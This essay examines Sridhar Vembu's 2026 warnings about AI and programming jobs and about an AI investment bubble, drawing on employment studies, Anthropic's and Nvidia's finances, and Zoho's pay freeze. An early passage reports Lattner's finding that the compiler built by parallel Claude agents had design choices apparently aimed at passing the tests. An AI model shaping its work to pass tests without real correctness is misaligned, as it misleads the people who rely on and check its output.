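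A compiler translates a program, here one written in C, into instructions that a processor can run. Building one is a hard test because many complicated parts have to work together and almost any error matters. Lattner, who built the widely used C compiler Clang, explains in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) that one wrong translation can silently break other people's programs.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini ran the project at Anthropic. He ran 16 agents in parallel, all using the newer Opus 4.6 model. They wrote about 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler can build the core of the Linux operating system for three families of processor, and it passes 99% of the tests in most standard compiler test suites.

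But Carlini gave the agents a lot of help. When they started on Linux, they all ran into the same bug and overwrote one another's repairs. He solved this by having GCC, a mature free compiler, build most of the files, chosen at random, while the new compiler built the rest. If Linux then failed, the fault had to be in the files the new compiler had built, so each agent could look for a different bug. The finished compiler still relies on GCC for one early step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs. The code it produces is less efficient than GCC's, even when GCC's optimisations are turned off. Near the end of the project, new features often broke old ones.

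Lattner calls the compiler a "competent textbook implementation" and a real milestone, but he found design choices that seemed aimed at passing the tests, and he doubts that it would work well far beyond them. Compilers also suit AI unusually well, since engineers have documented them for decades and can check the results automatically. Zoho's programmers rarely have those advantages, because new software such as a payroll program has no finished version to compare it with. The compiler is strong evidence that AI can build large systems to a clear specification, but weaker evidence that programmers in general need another livelihood. Lattner expects AI to bring more software rather than fewer programmers.

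Vembu also gave no timetable or employment figures, as South First's *Vembu’s ‘alternative livelihoods’ warning jolts coders* (2026), an opinion piece by the head of an AI company, points out. The piece quotes the actor and entrepreneur Arvind Swamy, who expected engineering to survive but thought the Indian industry's "headcount and arbitrage model" would break. Akshay Saini, who teaches programmers, called Vembu's statement bold but premature, because somebody still has to answer for the software when it fails.

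### Two futures, and who collects the rent

In the same post, Vembu described a long debate with Google's Gemini about an economy in which AI does most of the work. He compared it to arguing with "an extremely intelligent economic philosopher" and came away seeing two possible futures. In the good one, AI makes most human skill with technology redundant, and technology fades into the background as digital watches have. People then have more time for family, nature, music, festivals and faith. In the bad one, a few owners control the AI and charge everyone else rent. Business Today's *‘I include myself’* (2026) reports that he thought the good future best suited small rural communities, and that he already lived this way.

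The ownership question goes back to his 2023 posts about a "magical AI" and "toll gates". *Sridhar Vembu of ZOHO has a unique take on AI growth*, a forum thread that reproduces one of them, includes his example of a technology without rent, India's practically free digital payment system, UPI. UPI is a helpful model for access, but moving a payment record takes very little computing, while AI needs expensive chips and a lot of electricity. Someone would have to pay for these even if no monopoly owned the AI system.

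The good future also leaves open a question Vembu raised in 2023, which was how people without jobs would pay for what they need. He accepted that village life is fulfilling only if rural poverty can be solved, but he didn't explain how AI would solve it. He can live in a village without depending on local income because he co-founded a large software company.

In January he had suggested where people might turn, predicting that caring for the environment, children and old people, and giving spiritual guidance, could become more valuable than writing code. NDTV's *Zoho's Sridhar Vembu Says AI Cannot Replace Purpose-Driven Professions* reports another post, without giving its date, in which he wrote that AI may challenge people who base their self-worth on their intellect or the economic value they add. He contrasted such people with those who leave well-paid jobs to farm, priests who perform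 daily rituals in empty temples, and classical musicians who play to small audiences.

The second claim, about meaning, is plausible, since a priest who doesn't need a congregation won't quit because of a chatbot. The first, about economic value, is much less certain. If AI makes most people richer, they may pay more for human care. But if it pushes millions of office workers into care work while their former employers keep the gains, carers' wages could fall.

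### New jobs at the summit, and second thoughts in April

On 17 February, eleven days after he told coders to look for other livelihoods, Vembu predicted at the India AI Impact Summit that AI would create jobs. He argued that earlier waves of technology had done so, and that software engineers "have to get closer to the customer". He also reported "massive productivity gains" in Zoho's own software development, according to New Kerala's *India Bets on Small AI Models for Efficiency, Says Zoho's Sridhar Vembu*.

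The two statements can both be true. Someone who only turns specifications into code may need other work, while someone who understands hospitals or tax law and can direct an AI may find more work. His January advice to specialise fits this reading. But if he meant that engineers should learn their customers' business, "alternative livelihoods" was a dramatic way to say it, and in the rest of that post he imagined a world that hardly needs human technologists. The comparison with earlier technologies is inconclusive too, because none of them could do so many kinds of mental work.

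In April his forecast was closer to the one he gave at the summit. On the 19th he wrote that he tells Zoho's engineers to be "very good domain experts", because customers pay for knowledge of their field along with reliability, security and support. He said people still "hotly debated" the productivity gains from AI. Zoho reached a working prototype much faster, he said, but a finished product required much more work, and AI could not speed up every stage. Business Today's *Don't obsess over coding* (2026) reported that he told his teams not to obsess over programmer productivity.

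A simple formula, which engineers know as Amdahl's law, shows how much this matters. If AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor of *s*, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

*S* = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

Doing three working weeks' work in one day is a 15-fold speedup. The table compares this with the limiting case, in which AI does its share of the work instantly.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Whole job, AI part 15 times as fast | Whole job, AI part instant |
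|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.39 times as fast | 1.43 times |
| 50% | 1.88 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 6.25 times | 10 times |

Brooks argued in 1986 that removing all accidental complexity could not make programmers ten times as productive unless it took up more than nine-tenths of their effort. Vembu's 90% is boilerplate's share of the code. Boilerplate takes less thought per line than the rest, so its share of the effort is probably much smaller. If so, his tenfold goal would also require AI to help with the essential complexity, which in March 2025 he had left to people.

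### What the 2026 studies found

Vembu's account of the security tool implies that one person did 36 to 48 months' worth of work in a month. People tend to repeat the most dramatic stories, and this comparison depends on a guess about how long a team would have taken. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) gives a better idea of the average. It followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double, and the share that colleagues later undid did not rise.

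He and colleagues checked whether developers were splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet a target, and found that the median change had instead grown from 35 lines to 61. The order had little immediate effect. Each developer's output began to rise only when that person started using AI, and it took about nine months to double. This gives some support to Zoho's policy of letting engineers choose their own tools, although the order may have persuaded some people to try AI. Developers also worked about one more day a month, and the share of their activity outside office hours rose from 7% to 11%, so part of the gain came from longer hours.

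Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). At the 180% figure, each release took a little over twice as much coding as before. Some of the extra work may have improved the releases, but downloads did not rise to match. These findings fit Vembu's April remark about prototypes and products much better than they fit his February post.

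Programmers' jobs depend on whether customers will want enough extra software to keep everyone busy. If each programmer produces twice as much and customers buy only 30% more, the industry needs about a third fewer programmers. So a modest rise in releases isn't necessarily good for programmers.

So far the clearest signs of harm concern young workers. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This gap between groups doesn't mean that 19% of them lost their jobs. It matches Vembu's January worry about junior engineers, but the lack of widespread displacement stated in the paper's title counts against a general collapse.

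Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring in Canada fell even in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that a weak economy explains at least part of the drop. AI could also reduce hiring without doing anyone's work if companies spend their salary budgets on AI, as Vembu said of his own industry in August 2026 (Deccan Chronicle's *AI, Data Centre Costs Slowing IT Hiring*).

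Neither employment study covers India, where the risk may be greater. Indian outsourcing companies have long billed many clients by the number of people assigned to a project. If AI lets half as many people complete the same project, a company that bills this way loses revenue as well as jobs, unless it can charge for the result instead.

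## The 2026 bubble warnings and what AI spending did to Zoho

In 2025 Vembu twice said that the AI boom was deflating, but by May 2026 it had grown. On the 24th he wrote on X that "AI is clearly an investment bubble" and "the biggest bubble yet", as Business Today's *'AI is the biggest investment bubble yet'* (2026) reported. He accepted that every big wave of technology sets off a financial bubble, so calling AI one "doesn't negate the tech itself". He said the difficulty was getting through it "without losing one's shirt".

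Vembu was replying to Bull Theory, an anonymous account that claimed much of the demand for cloud computing was circular. He did not comment on its figures.

### How circular financing works

Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI start-up and pays in credits for its own servers. The start-up gives it shares and uses the credits to train a model. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue, although no outside customer has paid anything. If running the servers cost $6 billion, it also reports a $4 billion profit. But it has spent $6 billion in cash and received only shares. If the start-up fails, the cloud company has to write off those shares, and its $4 billion profit becomes a $6 billion loss.

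But if users pay $8 billion of the start-up's next $10 billion bill, only $2 billion of the cloud company's revenue depends on investors. So the existence of such deals proves little, and the share of the start-up's bills that its users cover matters much more.

Amazon and Anthropic have a deal of this kind. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Amazon had just invested another $5 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic had promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud within ten years. Even the full $25 billion of new investment would cover at most a quarter of that spending.

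Bull Theory claimed that OpenAI and Anthropic account for more than half of the backlog of future orders at Microsoft, Oracle, Google and Amazon. No filing or major news report seems to confirm that share, but it is plausible, since Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI made up about 45% of its backlog. Bull Theory also put OpenAI's annual cloud bill at over $60 billion, twice its revenue. That figure is also unconfirmed. Bull Theory may have mistaken a future commitment for a current bill, since OpenAI's contract with Oracle is worth about $300 billion over roughly five years from 2027, an average of $60 billion a year.

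Its third claim was that Anthropic had spent $2.66 billion on Amazon's cloud in nine months, "basically 100%" of its revenue at the time. Anthropic's filing for its planned stock market listing shows revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 1,206% more than a year earlier, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). That implies about $2.5 billion for the same months of 2025. If Bull Theory meant those months and had the Amazon figure right, its ratio was about right, but it was badly out of date by May 2026. In the first nine months of 2026, revenue covered about 96% of Anthropic's $34.5 billion of operating expenses, including computing.

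Most of that revenue comes from businesses. PitchBook (2026) put their share at 80% in June and counted more than 1,000 customers with contracts above $1 million a year. Some of these sales still go through Amazon and Google, which are Anthropic investors and sell its models on their cloud platforms. If a customer pays Amazon $100 for Claude and Amazon keeps $20, Anthropic can report revenue of $100 (gross) or $80 (net). City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* reports that Anthropic counts some such sales gross while OpenAI counts some of its own net, so the two companies' revenues are hard to compare.

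### Share prices and sales

A week after the first post, Vembu listed companies by the ratio of their market value to their yearly sales, with Nvidia at 20, Micron at 19, Alphabet at 11 and Microsoft at 10. He borrowed an argument from Scott McNealy, the former head of Sun Microsystems, who said after the dot-com crash that a company valued at ten times its sales would have to hand over all its revenue for ten years to pay back its investors. "This is an insane bubble, even bigger than 1999," Vembu wrote, according to Business Today (2026).

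Several people replied that he had left out profit margins. The number of years of current profit that a buyer pays for is

price-to-earnings = price-to-sales / net margin

A hardware maker with a 10% profit margin and a price of ten times annual sales is priced at 100 years of profit. Nvidia is priced at 20 times sales, but its margin is 63%, which works out to 32 years of profit. That is expensive but not absurd for a company whose sales are doubling every year, so Vembu's price-to-sales measure greatly exaggerates the resemblance to 1999. But his critics assumed Nvidia's margin would last. It is high because customers are competing for scarce chips, and it would fall if they stopped.

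### Krishna's arithmetic and Zoho's alternative

In June, Vembu argued that suppliers profit from the AI frenzy immediately, while buyers must keep paying for years. On 22 June (the date is from Rediff), he cited IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, who had called data centre construction a bubble.

Krishna had set out his reasoning in a podcast interview in late 2025. He estimated that a data centre drawing one gigawatt costs about $80 billion to build and equip. Companies had announced plans for around 100 gigawatts, which would cost about $8 trillion. He thought they would need about $800 billion of profit a year just to pay the interest. He also expected that they would have to replace the equipment after about five years, and spreading $8 trillion over that period adds $1.6 trillion a year.

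Each step can be disputed. Interest of $800 billion implies a rate of 10%, and the richest technology companies can borrow at about half that. Buildings and power lines last much longer than five years. Most importantly, companies can cancel the data centres they have announced if customers don't appear. Krishna's calculation is best read as a warning about what would happen if they built everything they had announced. IBM has largely stayed out of the race, so it also has a commercial reason to doubt it.

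Vembu wrote that Zoho would "not chase the investment bubble" and would put money into data curation (choosing and cleaning the material a model learns from), reinforcement learning, and compilers that help verify what AI produces. DT Next's *Vembu, IBM chief on same page over AI spend* quotes him as calling this "normal prudence" and telling anyone who found it defeatist that "we will talk in 5 years." The plan fits his view in February 2025 that AI needed more research, which "does not mean throwing a lot more money at it" (Business Today, 2025).

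Compilers can help because they reject code that breaks certain rules, such as code that adds a date to a sum of money. An AI agent can then correct its mistake and try again without anyone reading the code. This works only for errors that someone can express as a rule of the language. A compiler will still accept a payroll program that applies last year's tax rate. Compilers therefore reduce the checking that Vembu complained about in 2025, but not the part that requires knowledge of the customer's business.

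### What the boom cost Zoho

Zoho stayed out of the investment race but was still exposed to its effects on prices. On 2 August Vembu wrote that the IT industry, including Zoho, had avoided large layoffs but was creating few new jobs, according to Rediff's *Sridhar Vembu On Why AI Is Not Creating New IT Jobs* (2026). He said companies were spending on AI and data centres what they would otherwise have spent on new staff. In the same post, which Deccan Chronicle reported at length, he said Zoho's corporate customers were also moving their IT budgets towards AI. Zoho thus faced higher costs and more competition for its customers' spending.

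Later that month he said that memory and AI token prices had made business "very difficult" and that Zoho was struggling to keep its own prices down. He cited a 500% rise in memory prices over twelve months. The Free Press Journal gave a smaller example, in which certain memory kits rose from $90 to $425, or about 370%. Data centres had bought up much of the supply. Business Today's *Phone, laptop price shock in 2026?* (2026) reported that Vembu also linked rising phone and laptop prices to the boom. He concluded that programming languages could no longer treat memory as free, and said he was working on ones that use less of it.

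On 13 October he announced that Zoho's staff would not get their usual pay rise that year and that the company had cut its marketing budget. *Zoho pauses pay hikes, trims marketing spend* (Malik, 2026) quotes him as blaming a "massive 4-fold increase in server prices" and AI use that was "increasing rapidly". He apologised to the staff and said that Zoho had not increased its headcount for 18 months, that it would work hard to avoid mass layoffs, and that the outlook for software jobs in general was "grim". According to Prokerala's *Zoho freezes pay hikes as AI-driven costs rise dramatically*, the next three to five years would show whether the company had reinvented itself.

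Higher server prices can use up money that a company could have spent on pay rises. A hypothetical software company spends $100 million a year on salaries and $5 million on servers. If server prices quadruple and it buys the same machines, it has to spend another $15 million, more than the $8 million an 8% pay rise would have cost.

But server prices can't fully explain Zoho's hiring freeze. The freeze began in April 2025, eighteen months before October 2026, while the Free Press Journal's memory figures begin in August 2025, when the price was still $90. Zoho had stopped growing its workforce before memory became expensive and before the coding tools that impressed Vembu came out. Another possible reason, from his August post, is that the "over-saturated global software market" may not need much more software. He compared software to a commodity industry, in which companies compete on quality,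 reliability and brand, and grow much more slowly.

### Who is paying for the data centres

Vembu said in August that it was "not clear" AI companies would make the profits needed to justify their capital spending. *Dead Load* (Rastogi, 2026), a column by a former Morgan Stanley portfolio manager, reports that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects this year. In the September quarter, only Microsoft still paid for these projects entirely with cash from its operations. The other three sold bonds or shares to make up the difference. Amazon, for example, spent $77 billion and generated $42 billion from its operations.

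Rastogi also adds up the payments the four companies have committed to make regardless of demand, including debt, purchase orders and leases that have not started. The total rose from about $400 billion in 2023 to $3.1 trillion, or from 1.2 to 4.6 years of their operating cash flow. None of them is close to default, and the payments are spread over many years. But companies that once funded their building from their own profits now rely more on investors' confidence, which makes Vembu's warning more serious than it was in 2025.

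Rastogi estimates the revenue needed to justify this spending by adapting a rule of thumb from David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital. If the companies that use the data centres need a 50% margin, $700 billion of spending requires $1.4 trillion of sales. Rastogi puts OpenAI's revenue at about $50 billion a year. Anthropic's latest quarter comes to $68 billion at an annual rate, so the two together earn about 8% of the required amount. That comparison is too harsh, because the four companies also earn money from their own AI products and use data centres for search, advertising and ordinary cloud services. Even so, revenue would have to grow several times over.

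Anthropic's revenue has been growing about that fast. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) gives the company's results for the two latest quarters, and *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) gives revenue for the first. The first quarter's operating loss can be calculated from MarketWatch's nine-month total.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Increase on previous quarter | Operating profit or loss |
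|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | – | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $6.9 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $5.4 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Growth slowed in dollars as well as in percentages. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. The company had committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing. MarketWatch reports that $69.8 billion of this falls due by the end of September 2027 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030.

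If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, the first year's commitments alone would use up all of it. If it kept rising by $5.4 billion a quarter, Anthropic would take in about $122 billion that year and an average of roughly $300 billion a year from then through 2030. The commitments would then take a little under 60% of revenue in the first year and under 40% afterwards. Anthropic can therefore meet its obligations without exponential growth, but its revenue must keep growing. Williams similarly concludes that the company's finances are surprisingly good but that it needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions.

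Nvidia's results look like a simpler answer to Vembu's doubts. Its quarterly revenue reached $115.8 billion in November 2026, double the figure a year earlier, and about 93% of it came from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

Those results can't show whether the buyers will earn a return, because Nvidia records a sale when it delivers the chips. The customer spends the following years trying to earn the money back, and if it fails, Nvidia's past revenue doesn't change. Cisco, which sold much of the equipment for the early internet, increased its sales by more than half in the financial year that ended in July 2000, four months after its shares had peaked. The economist Torsten Slok thinks the AI industry's profits still come from investors rather than from what customers pay, as reported by Rogelberg (2026) in *Top economist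 warns that the AI math doesn’t make sense*. Nvidia's revenue is a cost to its buyers, so its fast growth raises the amount that users must eventually pay.

The buyers' profits are also an uncertain guide. If a company buys $60 billion of chips and expects them to last six years, it records a cost of $10 billion a year. If the chips last only three years, the true cost is $20 billion a year. In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry claimed that large AI companies were overstating profits by overestimating how long their chips would last, and put the overstatement at $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Nolan, 2025, *AI isn’t a bubble—but it’s showing warning signs*).

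### Reasons to doubt that it is a bubble

The analyst Azeem Azhar, whose work Nolan described in that article, distinguishes a bubble from a boom by whether earnings eventually catch up with prices. He tracks the AI industry with five gauges and calls it a bubble when at least three are red. In November 2025 only one gauge was red, because AI revenue covered about a sixth of the industry's investment.

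A year later there is better evidence on his side. Anthropic's quarterly revenue has grown twelvefold in a year, most of it from businesses that can stop paying. Computing capacity is short, whereas after the telecom boom companies had laid far more fibre than anyone used. Anthropic says its short-term computing contracts cost "significantly more" than its long-term ones, and Vembu's complaint about fourfold server prices is further evidence of a shortage. Excluding share-based pay and charitable charges, Anthropic made a 15% operating margin in the third quarter. The largest builders are also highly profitable, unlike many of the firms that failed in 2000.

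According to Morningstar's *GQG*, fund managers at GQG Partners argue that the orders for chips and memory rest on unproven hopes about future demand and prices, and they point to possible price wars as business customers look for cheaper models. They also cite slowing gains from new models, but OpenAI's record of faster improvement in 2026 counts against that. Their point about prices is stronger, because AI can become enormously useful while competition passes most of the benefit on to customers, and in that case the investors who paid for the data centres lose money. Vembu, who wants to "commoditise intelligence", hopes for this outcome.

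Today's shortage is weaker evidence than it looks, because investors' money pays for some of the demand that causes it. Share prices had also begun to fall by November. Rastogi reports that the main index of American chip stocks dropped 12.25% on the 5th, leaving it more than a third below its June peak. One bad day on the stock market doesn't show whether there is a bubble, and it didn't in 2025 either. On present figures, the build-out is a very large bet on continued growth, and calling it a bubble is a reasonable forecast rather than an established fact.

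### How a bubble and job losses fit together

On 29 October Vembu warned that one person with AI might do the work of ten in "any job performed on the computer". Businesses that could never afford a software engineer or a digital marketer might now hire one, so he did not conclude that 90% of such workers would have nothing to do. But IANS's *AI risk real but more businesses can afford software engineers now* (2026) reported that he expected a "painful rebalancing".

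As with programmers, the effect on jobs depends on how much more customers buy. If each worker produced ten times as much and customers bought four times as much, 60% of the jobs would disappear. Vembu's hope for new customers is hard to reconcile with his August remark about a saturated market, unless he meant that large companies have enough standard software while small ones still lack programs made for their needs. He has also said that highly automated factories will not provide enough replacement jobs, and that political pressure in India for a universal basic income will probably grow.

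AI could be the biggest bubble yet and still do the work of nine people out of ten, because investors can overpay for a technology that works. In the 1840s, for example, railways transformed Britain but ruined many of their shareholders.

AI can reduce hiring in two ways. It can let each employee produce more, so that a company needs fewer of them, or it can take up money that would have paid for new staff, even if it does none of their work. Vembu described the budget effect in August and the productivity effect in October. After a crash in AI investment, cheaper servers and memory would free some of Zoho's budget for hiring, but its engineers would keep their coding tools and need no more colleagues than before. If the crash left a glut of computing power that made those tools cheaper to run, the productivity effect could even speed up.

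Zoho's own AI spending complicates Vembu's case. The company has no outside shareholders to impress, and Vembu, its chief scientist, distrusts the boom, yet its AI use is growing so fast that he has trouble containing the cost. This growth is stronger evidence of real demand than a sale to a start-up that pays with its supplier's money. It does not yet show that the spending earns a return, since Zoho is funding it partly by withholding pay rises and has not said that AI brings in more than it costs.
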